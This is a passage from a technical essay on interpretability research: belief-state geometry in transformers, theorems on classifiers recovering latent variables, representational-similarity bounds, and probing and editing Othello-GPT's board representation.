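Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from known hidden Markov models and looked for the belief states in the activations. Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. Each state emits one particular symbol 77% of the time, and the process stays in the same state 90% of the time.

An observer of this process never becomes certain of its hidden state. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for each state, seeing an A raises the probability of the state that favours A to 85%. A second A raises it to 97%, while a B instead lowers it to 36% and raises the probability of the state that favours B to 59%.

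Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. (The general term for such a shape, with any number of corners, is a simplex.) Each symbol moves the point by its own fixed rule, and applying the three rules repeatedly in every possible order produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory thus makes a detailed prediction about the activations, which a network is unlikely to match by accident.

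The transformer had four layers and 64 activations per position. Using a linear probe on the final layer, Shai and colleagues found a plane in the 64-dimensional space in which the activations formed the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell along with the network's prediction loss. To check that the probe was not creating the pattern itself, they shuffled the beliefs so that each input was paired with the wrong one. The probe then placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

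However, Mess3 is a fairly weak test of whether a network learns more than next-symbol probabilities. Under the published transition probabilities, the chance of an A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability that the process is in the state that favours A, and the same holds for the other two symbols. The next-symbol probabilities are therefore the belief state scaled down and shifted by a constant. Any accurate network has to output a smaller copy of the fractal, so finding the fractal in the last layer is less surprising.

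The second process, Random-Random-XOR, removes this link. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they agree. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer must remember it to predict the third. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol odds.

For each pair of belief states, Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network's representations were. These distances closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R-squared 0.95) but only loosely followed the distances between the next-symbol probabilities (R-squared 0.31). So the network represented histories differently when they had the same next-symbol probabilities but different probabilities for later symbols. The belief geometry appeared only in the activations of all layers taken together, not in any single layer. This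 fits the theory, because the last layer has to deliver only the next-symbol probabilities and can drop other information about the beliefs.

Optimal prediction doesn't require this linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly, but a linear probe can't recover its belief states. The success of linear probes on trained transformers is therefore a finding about the solutions that training tends to produce. Shai and colleagues did not look for a circuit that carries out the belief updates.

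In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) investigated which of the many possible generators such a representation matches. A single quantum bit can generate one of their processes, the Bloch Walk, but a hidden Markov model needs infinitely many states to do so. They trained transformers and LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) on the Bloch Walk's output. The trained networks' activations mapped linearly onto beliefs about the state of the quantum bit, while those of untrained networks fitted poorly. The same happened with a process that no finite quantum system can generate.

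The networks and the computers that ran them were entirely classical. The quantum description matches because it is the most compact, and ordinary matrix multiplication gives the same probabilities for every sequence. A researcher who found this geometry without knowing the source would be right about the statistics of the data but wrong to conclude that a quantum bit had produced the data.

### What the network contributes

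Work from 2026 suggests that a network's representation depends on the data and, to a large extent, on the learner's inductive bias, the kind of solution it tends to reach when several are possible. One may therefore not be able to read the structure of the process directly off the network.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes together, three of the Mess3 type and two Bloch Walks. At each step they combined the five outputs into one of 432 symbols, so the five parts were not explicitly marked in the data. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state. A joint belief about all five has 3⁵ = 243 components, which vary in 242 dimensions because they must add up to a fixed total. Five separate beliefs vary in only two dimensions each, or ten in total. When the processes are independent, the separate beliefs contain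 all the information in the joint one.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. A joint representation would have needed 135. Larger networks with ample room for a joint representation also learned separate ones. These separate representations lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so a change in one belief barely affected the others.

In the more revealing experiment, the researchers added noise by sometimes replacing the combined symbol with a random one. An observer can't tell whether a given symbol is genuine, and a random symbol carries no information about any of the five processes, so the observer's beliefs about the five become correlated. Representing those beliefs separately then makes predictions less accurate. The transformers' activations nevertheless collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps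 at every noise level. At higher noise levels, they later expanded as further training favored the more accurate joint representation. At 20% noise, they remained close to the separate form. So a network whose activations divide into independent parts may have been trained on data for which the best beliefs about those parts are not independent.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks trained on random walks over a square grid. In the basic version, the walker takes 20 steps up, down, left or right and has to end where it started, with all such walks equally likely. The best forecast of the next step depends only on the walker's position and the number of steps taken. For example, a walker three squares to the right of the origin after five steps goes left with probability 36%, right with 16%, and up or down with 24% each, whatever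 route it took to get there.

In the transformers, the first attention layer computed the position by averaging the codes for the moves so far with nearly equal weights. The codes for the four moves pointed in four directions, so the average gave the displacement divided by the number of steps. Codes for each move's place in the sequence supplied the time. Together, these coordinates accounted for 86–99% of the variance in the activations right after attention in the three versions of the task whose results the study highlights. Later layers turned the coordinates into next-step probabilities.

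A version with obstacles tested whether the networks kept more information than they needed to predict the next step. At three squares, the walker could only go up or down, with the same odds at each, but its longer-term prospects differed. The transformers still represented the walker's position at these squares, even when they had only one layer. In a one-layer transformer, the attention step at a later point in the sequence reads the original moves again and cannot access the coordinates computed earlier. Distinguishing the three squares therefore did not improve its predictions. The distinction was a by-product of the averaging, which is an easy way to obtain the position whether or not all of it is useful.

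The study also trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. They matched the transformers' loss, the lowest possible, except that the smallest ones fell slightly short on the version with obstacles. Unlike the one-layer transformers, they had to distinguish the three squares, because their only record of the past is the activations they carry forward. A linear probe could also read the position and time from these activations, but these coordinates accounted for only 48–79% of the variance. They were mixed with other information, and the position never appeared on its own at a separate stage. Two networks can thus predict equally well and contain the same information about the world, yet differ in how easily the world state can be isolated.

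### Looking for belief states in ordinary text

The hidden states in all these experiments came from artificial processes with small sets of symbols. Nobody can write down the hidden Markov model behind English, so there is no true belief state to compare with a language model's activations. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to text. While Google's Gemma-2-2B language model generated 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The active direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 95% and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight.

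Since Jerpelea had the model that generated the text, he could calculate the exact belief of an ideal observer at every token. He then trained a new transformer on the text alone and probed it for this belief. The best layer gave an R-squared of 0.49. The state that the probe rated most likely was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

Most of this success does not depend on having learned how the hidden state moves. A second transformer, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability, still reached an R-squared of 0.41 on the ring documents, since a run of tokens in one state usually contains enough information to identify that state. Having learned the ring seems to explain only the remaining 0.08. In support of this, the gap disappeared on the part of each document before the first state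 change, where having learned the ring doesn't help.

The first transformer's arrangement of the eight states gave clearer evidence of the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state over those opening stretches, so that traces of a previous state could not create a false ring, and tried all 2,520 possible circular orders. The true order fitted best, although the ring explained only 38% of the variation between the averages. In the second transformer, the true order did not stand out.

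In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, for belief states that nobody had deliberately put there. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. Levinson grouped related features and looked for groups whose joint activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Thirteen groups were promising enough to test further.

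A triangle alone is weak evidence, because three features that respond to three kinds of text can produce one without representing any mixture of the three. Levinson therefore tested whether position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group did. Five of the thirteen groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three control groups made from random features did. But with only three controls, all of them would fail about a quarter of the time even if random groups passed as often as the real ones. Two of the controls also had nearly twice as many features as the largest real group, which made their best single feature harder to beat.

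A further test pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The controls scored between 0.15 and 0.36, about the same as most real groups. Only one group that passed the prediction test also scored higher than every control, at 0.42. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person.

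It is doubtful that even this group represents a belief state. The judge could rarely recognise text from the second-person corner. More importantly, position within the triangle predicted better than the best single feature only near the corners. In the interior, where the position should fall when the model is unsure between two possibilities, it had no predictive value (an average R-squared of −0.003, against 0.093 for the best single feature). The results fit a model that distinguishes first-person from third-person text, but they give little reason to think that it represents degrees of belief between the two.

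## Classifiers that recover hidden variables, and the assumptions this takes

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with the lowest possible expected cross-entropy must recover the latent variables behind its inputs, up to a linear transformation. This is less obvious than the case of a sequence model, which may have to track hidden states because later symbols depend on them. A classifier only assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes, so it seems to need only the information that the class depends on.

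### Three weather vanes

Suppose three weather stations, East, North and West, have identical weather vanes and cameras. At each station the arrow usually points in the direction the station is named after, but its direction varies. A classifier receives a photograph and outputs, for each station, a probability that the photograph was taken there.

The latent variable is the arrow's direction, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, where $z_1$ is its eastward part and $z_2$ its northward part. The arrow has length 1, so $z$ lies on a circle. Each station $c$ has a class vector $v_c$, its usual direction: (1, 0) for East, (0, 1) for North and (−1, 0) for West. The probability density of direction $z$ at station $c$ is proportional to

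$$e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}$$

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a circle or sphere, and $\kappa$ sets how tightly the directions cluster. At $\kappa = 2$, the arrow at East is about 7 times as likely to point east as north. If each station supplies equally many photographs, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each station:

| Arrow's direction | East | North | West |
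|---|---|---|---|
| 30° north of east | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| 30° south of east | 91% | 6% | 3% |

East is the best guess for both photographs, but the probabilities differ, so a classifier that minimises cross-entropy must distinguish the two. Differences within a class matter because they change the odds of the other classes.

### From equal probabilities to a linear relation

The encoder is everything in the network before the last layer, and it turns a photograph into a list of activations. $h(z)$ denotes the activations when the latent variable is $z$. The last layer has a list of weights $w_c$ for each class and gives class $c$ a probability proportional to $e^{w_c \cdot h(z)}$.

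At the lowest possible expected loss, these probabilities equal the true ones for every $z$. Dividing the probability of class $a$ by that of class $b$ and taking logarithms then gives

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot h(z) = \kappa\,(v_a - v_b)\cdot z$$

The left side is linear in the activations because the last layer is linear. The right side is linear in the latent variables because of the distribution we assumed.

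With $d$ latent dimensions, compare one class with $d$ others. This gives $d$ equations, which we can stack as

$$W h(z) = \kappa V z$$

where the rows of $W$ and $V$ are the differences between weights and between class vectors. If the class vectors are varied enough, $V$ is invertible. Then $W$ is invertible too: if some combination of its rows were zero, the same combination of the rows of $V$ would have to give zero for every $z$, which is impossible. Therefore

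$$h(z) = \kappa W^{-1} V z$$

So the activations are the latent variables multiplied by a fixed matrix. Reizinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a somewhat longer route.

### What "up to a linear transformation" allows

One optimal network for the weather vanes might output the true pair $(z_1, z_2)$. Another might output

$$h_1 = 2z_1 + z_2, \qquad h_2 = z_2$$

Its last layer can compensate. For example, with weights $\kappa(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ for East, it computes $\kappa z_1$, as the other network does. The two networks then give the same probabilities for every photograph.

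In the second network, the circle of directions is a slanted ellipse. The activations for east and west arrows are 4 units apart, while those for north and south arrows are 2.8 apart. The first activation mixes the two latent variables, so labelling it "eastward part" would be wrong, but a linear probe can still recover the direction, since $z_1 = (h_1 - h_2)/2$. The theorem therefore gives some support for using linear probes, but not for assuming that each unit represents one variable. It also rules out networks that fold the circle so that two directions coincide, or that distort it nonlinearly.

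### What each assumption contributes

1. The latent variables follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around each class vector, with the same $\kappa$ for all classes. This makes the right side of the key equation linear in $z$. Under another distribution, the activations would generally be a nonlinear function of the latent variables.
2. The classes are equally common. Otherwise each equation gains a constant, and the last layer in this theorem has no constants of its own to absorb it. This looks like the easiest assumption to relax.
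3. The map from latent variables to observations is continuous and never sends two values of $z$ to the same observation. Without this, no encoder could be sure to distinguish them. The observation also depends on nothing but $z$, so if the light varied between photographs, it would have to count as another latent variable.
4. The class vectors do not all lie on one line (or, in higher dimensions, in one plane or its equivalent). This takes at least $d + 1$ classes and makes $V$ invertible. With only East and West, the log odds are $2\kappa z_1$, and an optimal network could ignore $z_2$ entirely.
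5. The encoder can compute any continuous function and outputs exactly $d$ activations, which makes $W$ square. With more activations, a linear probe could still recover $z$, but the activations might contain other things as well.
6. There are infinitely many data, in the sense that the loss is an expected loss. On a finite sample, the lowest loss belongs to a network that gives every training photograph's actual station a probability near 1, whatever the true odds.
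7. Training reaches the global optimum. Only there do the predicted probabilities equal the true ones everywhere, and the whole proof starts from that equality.

A later theorem in *Complete or Sparse* (2026) covers latent variables that are irrelevant to the class. At the optimum, the part of the latent variables that matters for classification can still be recovered linearly, while the remaining dimensions may be nonlinear or arbitrary.

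Ordinary training can clearly violate the sixth assumption. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the activations for each class shrink to a single point late in training and other information is largely lost. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the classes overlap and the correct probabilities therefore vary within a class. If a network has learned to be certain about every training example, its probabilities don't vary within a class, so its activations don't have to either.

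### The source of the idea

The approach comes from contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels. Two altered copies of the same photograph form a pair, and the encoder learns to match each copy with its partner among copies of unrelated photographs. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the latent variables are spread evenly over a sphere and that, within a pair, one copy's latent variables follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on the other's.

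The proof has three steps. First, as the crowd grows without limit, the loss approaches a cross-entropy between the true distribution of the partner's latent variables and the one the encoder implies. Second, at the minimum, the dot product of any two outputs equals the dot product of the corresponding latent variables, up to a constant factor. Third, a map of the sphere that preserves dot products must be a rotation or a reflection. The encoder therefore cannot stretch a circle into an ellipse, so it recovers the latent variables more exactly than the classifier does.

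Reizinger and colleagues extended this work to classifiers using DIET, a method that gives each training example its own label and trains a network to identify which example an altered copy came from. Their proof for DIET holds for almost any labelling, including ordinary class labels.

### How well it works in practice

To test the theorem, Reizinger and colleagues drew latent variables around random class vectors and passed them through an invertible network to produce observations. They trained a second network to classify the observations, then fitted a linear map from its activations to the true latent variables. The table gives the R-squared of that map on fresh data. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments used 5 latent dimensions, 100 classes and $\kappa = 10$.

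| Setting | R-squared |
|---|---|
| As above | 99.8% |
| 10 latent dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 latent dimensions | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| $\kappa = 50$ | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution around each class vector | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution around each class vector | 85.4% |

The last two rows violate the assumption about the distribution, but the proof still holds for the normal distribution. This is because the log ratio of two normal densities is still linear in $z$ when the variances are equal and the class vectors have length 1.

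The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails, and its log density depends on the absolute distance from the class vector in each coordinate. Every coordinate of every class vector lies between −1 and 1. Once a latent variable passes those limits, moving it further out doesn't change the odds between classes, so even a perfect classifier need not track how far out it is. This is consistent with a further test by Reizinger and colleagues, in which the score fell as they included more of the tails.

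They also gave random labels to up to 80% of the examples, with little effect on the score. They argue that symmetrical noise leaves the optimal log odds unchanged. That isn't quite right, because random labels pull all the probabilities towards one another. The robustness is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't explain.

Results on images are harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to recognise the category of an object in several collections of images with known properties, then used a linear map to predict other properties from the networks' activations. In Shapes 3D, a collection of rendered scenes, the correlation between predicted and actual object size was 0.21 for predictions from raw pixels and 0.99 for predictions from the activations of a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The lowest correlation for a convolutional network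 was 0.71, for vertical position in photographs of real objects.

The theorem does not predict these impressive numbers. In dSprites, another of the collections, each of three shapes appears at every position, so position carries no information about the category, and an optimal classifier could encode position in any way or discard it. The trained network kept it (with a correlation of 0.99, against 0.92 from the pixels), which reflects the inductive bias of such networks more than it reflects cross-entropy.

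Linear classifiers applied to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, could predict most of 17 human-annotated properties better than chance. Classifiers could also predict some of these properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark, from untrained networks or from the pixels. Reizinger and colleagues concede that the annotated properties are probably not the true latent variables.

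### When the loss is only nearly optimal

In the simulations with 20 dimensions and with $\kappa = 50$, the data satisfied every assumption of the theorem, but the network still recovered the latent variables poorly. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which comes close to its minimum as soon as the network has learned some coarse features. After that, the gradient (which determines how training adjusts the weights) is weaker than the noise from using small batches of examples, and training stalls. If they are right, a network can have a nearly optimal loss without having recovered the latent variables.

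*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen however small the gap in the loss. The paper studied pairs of networks with the kind of last layer described above, including language models, whose classes are tokens. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their activations and class weights are varied enough, then by a known theorem their activations are linear transformations of each other. Recovering the latent variables is the special case in which one network outputs the true $z$.

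Their counterexample shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks' probabilities, and therefore the gap in their loss, can be arbitrarily small while their activations remain far from linearly related.

A simple version needs a fourth weather station, South. Network A outputs the true direction of the arrow. Network B does the same, except that it swaps the positions of photographs from around west with those from around south, and swaps the West and South stations' weights to match. The order around its circle is therefore East, North, South, West.

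Take a photograph with the arrow pointing due west, and let $\kappa = 6$. The two networks give these probabilities:

| Network | West | South | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| B | 99.5% | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 0.25% |

The probabilities the two networks assign to North and East differ by a factor of 400, but the divergence is only 0.015 because both networks give these stations very low probability. At $\kappa = 12$ the divergence is 0.00007, because the difference in log probabilities grows in proportion to $\kappa$ while the probabilities that weight it shrink exponentially.

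No linear map can turn A's activations into B's, because a linear map sends opposite points to opposite points, and the east and west arrows are opposite each other in A but at right angles in B. Network B has to break the circle at the borders between stations. A real network is continuous, so it can only approximate each break with a very steep transition, but at high $\kappa$ few photographs fall near the borders.

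Nielsen and colleagues simulated a construction of this type. As they increased the length of the class weight vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of activations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001. They also proved that if every input has only one possible label, two networks can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss even though no linear map relates their activations.

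So the guarantee that nearly optimal loss gives for a model's outputs, as with the school grades, does not extend to its activations.

Something similar happens in trained networks, at least small ones. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, using an encoder with only two outputs. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55, although their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. Networks that are about equally good can therefore arrange their classes differently. However, the divergence between the two networks' predicted distributions was above 1.1, which is too large for the pair to be a real-life case of the counterexample.

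### Distances that restore the implication

The counterexample works because the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives almost no weight to improbable classes. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a distance based on how much differences in log probabilities vary across inputs and labels, after rescaling. This distance gives full weight to disagreements about rare classes. If it is at most $\varepsilon$ for two networks, and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of activations. In the simulated counterexample, the distance stayed at about 1.32.

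Since the dissimilarity measure runs from 0 to 1, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.01 for 50 activations. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply.

A simpler distance appears in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026). The logits are the numbers $w_c \cdot h$ from which the last layer computes its probabilities, shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance between two networks is

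$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = E\,\lVert u(X) - u'(X) \rVert^2$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are their lists of logits. If this is small compared with how much the logits vary across inputs, the activations must be close to linear transformations of each other. For the due-west photograph, the squared difference between networks A and B is $2\kappa^2$, so it rises from 72 to 288 as $\kappa$ goes from 6 to 12, even though the divergence almost vanishes.

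A small Kullback–Leibler divergence does imply a small logit distance if both networks give every class a probability of at least some $\tau$ below 1/3:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

This guarantee is little help in practice. A language model with 50,000 tokens must give some tokens a probability of 1/50,000 or less, so $\tau$ can be no larger than that. Even with $\tau$ at 1/50,000, the divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 to guarantee a squared logit distance below 1. A test loss can't show that the logits are close either, because the labels contain very little information about the exact probabilities of classes that almost never occur.

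In distillation, where one network learns to copy another, the original's logits are available. On an artificial task with seven classes, Nielsen and colleagues trained some copies to minimise the divergence from the original and others to minimise the logit distance. All had an accuracy of 99.9%. The mean canonical correlation with the original was 0.58 for the copies trained on divergence and 0.999 for those trained on logits. With images of birds, a linear probe could read attributes such as crest colour from the original and, less accurately, from the copies trained on logits, but barely from those trained on divergence.

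On both tasks, though, the copies trained on logits also had lower divergence, so part of the gap may come from how well each objective trains rather than from what a small divergence allows.

Networks trained in practice may do better than the worst case. In the 2025 experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned distributions that were closer by the first of these distances, and their representations were more alike. This is a tendency of large networks, and the loss does not require it.

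## Othello moves and taxi routes: predicting legal moves without the full state

In a board game, the hidden state is the position on the board. It is far more complex than the direction of a weather vane, but a short program can still compute it exactly from the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore used Othello in *Emergent World Representations* to study what a network learns from move sequences alone. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

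Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as F4 or D3, and had to predict the next one. Nothing in the data indicated that there is a board, that D3 is next to D4, or that discs change colour. Because the moves are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every other square zero. Two boards with the same legal moves therefore have the same best prediction, even if their discs differ.

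In games that were not in the training data, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues also trained a network without any of the games that start with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

This measure is lenient because a network can get a perfect score by predicting only one legal move per board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probabilities that Othello-GPT assigns to all illegal moves. The total tends to rise as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

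### Finding the board

To test whether the network represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, which is poor, since a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 24%. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, was wrong on just 1.7%.

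*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself, so the probe, rather than Othello-GPT, may have computed the board. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by applying the same kind of probe to an untrained network, whose activations also carry information about the moves. The probe was wrong on at least 25% of squares. But training might only have arranged that information so that a probe could compute the board from it more easily.

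Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got more accurate linear probes by changing the labels. They labeled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, whereas their linear probes for black and white never got above 75%.

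A linear probe can fail to read a disc's colour because the turn changes after every move. Suppose the network stores +1 for a square when the disc there is "mine" (it belongs to the player about to move) and −1 when it is "yours" (it belongs to the opponent). A black disc that stays where it is then gives +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is to move. To read its colour, a probe would have to reverse the sign whenever white is to move, which a linear probe cannot do because its weights are fixed. A nonlinear probe can combine the stored number with information about whose turn it is to recover the colour.

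So the network did represent the board in a simple form, but the first probes tested for a different one. The "mine" and "yours" labels also suit the task better, because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

### Changing the board inside the network

Even a successful probe leaves open whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the board inside Othello-GPT while leaving the list of moves as it was:

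1. They gave the network the beginning of a game and picked a square.
2. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe gave the square a different state, for example black instead of white. They did this at several layers in a row, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board.
3. They let the network finish its computation and looked at its most probable moves, taking as many as there are legal moves on the edited board. They then counted the legal moves missing from this list plus the illegal moves on it.

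Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 such errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. If the network had worked out legal moves without using its board information, the edit would not have made the predictions match the new board.

Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Because no training game could have contained these boards, the network had to derive the moves from the squares rather than match the board to a remembered position.

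Such a flexible search for new activations might change more than the chosen square. Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit, adding a multiple of one fixed vector, the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that square. This worked at least as well. Flipping a disc left an average of 0.10 errors and removing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 in both cases without an edit.

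The edits don't show how the network computes the board from the moves, because they overwrite the result of that step. They also don't show that the network uses one general procedure to get legal moves from the board, because hundreds of separate rules, each depending on a few squares, would respond to the edits in the same way.

### Do other networks learn the same thing?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Versions that started without language training failed 2.8% to 5.5% of the time when they had to produce two moves in a row. This increase is surprisingly large, because after a legal first move the network only has to continue an ordinary game.

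Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one network's activations to another's, rather than training probes. After alignment, the average similarity between pairs of networks ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies provided.

That seems too strong. The comparison used networks trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose an illegal move 24% to 38% of the time. The networks' activations may be alike because they all record which squares are occupied, or how far the game has progressed. The replication does show that more than one architecture can learn to predict legal moves. The edits remain better evidence that a network uses a representation of the board.

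### Rules for a few squares at a time

An ordinary Othello program starts with four discs and updates the board after each move. Othello-GPT cannot work this way, because Nanda and colleagues note that it would need about as many layers as the game has moves. It has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to compute the current board from the list of moves in fewer steps.

Part of that route seems to be rules of thumb. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron (a single unit) from earlier work that follows a rule about four neighbouring squares in a line. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning they belong to the player who has just moved. This is often right, because a move tends to capture discs next to it. But the rule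 doesn't depend on whether the line ends in a disc of the right colour, so other neurons have to correct it when it is wrong.

Researchers call such a collection of rules a bag of heuristics. Each rule applies to a few squares and may be unreliable by itself, but together they nearly always give the right answer.

Singh and colleagues searched for rules of this kind automatically. They trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the state of each square, the last move and the discs that had just changed colour. They limited each tree to at most four yes-or-no tests in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical neuron might respond when one square is empty, its diagonal neighbour is "yours" and the next square along the diagonal is "mine", a pattern that makes it legal to move to the empty square.

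To test whether the network relies on these neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off the ones for a particular line through a square. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of a move to that square fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that line made the move legal, and in 8% of cases where a different line did. This suggests that the neurons tend to be specific to particular lines. But the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the cases where its own line was switched off, so the network has other ways to recognise it.

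Another of their experiments supports the view that the board itself matters. They took the activations after layer 5, removed the directions that the linear probe uses for each square, and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, compared with 99.4% before the removal. So that layer held no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read.

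### Testing what a network learns next

Probes and edits examine a network that has finished learning. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested how a network already trained to predict sequences learns a new task. If it has learned that the board determines everything that matters in the game, it should use the board to generalise what it learns in the new task. They call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike the usual kind of probe, it does not read a quantity from the network's activations.

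Their simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions, which they call a lattice. The walker starts at position 1 and can step right (R), step left (L) or stay. It cannot step off either end. The sequences "R" and "R, R, L" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

Vafa and colleagues gave each position a random label, 0 or 1. They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of the position where it ends, and had the network label new sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

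Let $\phi(x)$ be the state after sequence $x$, and let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the label that the network gives to $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The first score measures how often the network treats equal states alike:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

The second measures how often it treats different states differently:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

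Both scores are necessary because a network that always outputs 1 is perfect on the first but fails the second. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested a transformer and four networks that keep a running summary of the sequence. The table shows each score without and with earlier training on sequences.

| Network | Lattice, equal states | Lattice, different states | Othello, equal states | Othello, different states |
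|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

After pretraining, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the lattice and more than 99% in Othello. On the lattice, pretraining made all five networks better at treating equal states alike, but none came close to a perfect score, and the transformer did worst. Scores were higher on lattices with fewer positions.

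On Othello, the transformer's score for treating equal boards alike was 0.708 without pretraining and 0.703 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Its score for treating different boards differently fell with pretraining. Judging by these two scores, pretraining to predict legal moves did not help the transformer generalise by board.

### Boards that are wrong but good enough

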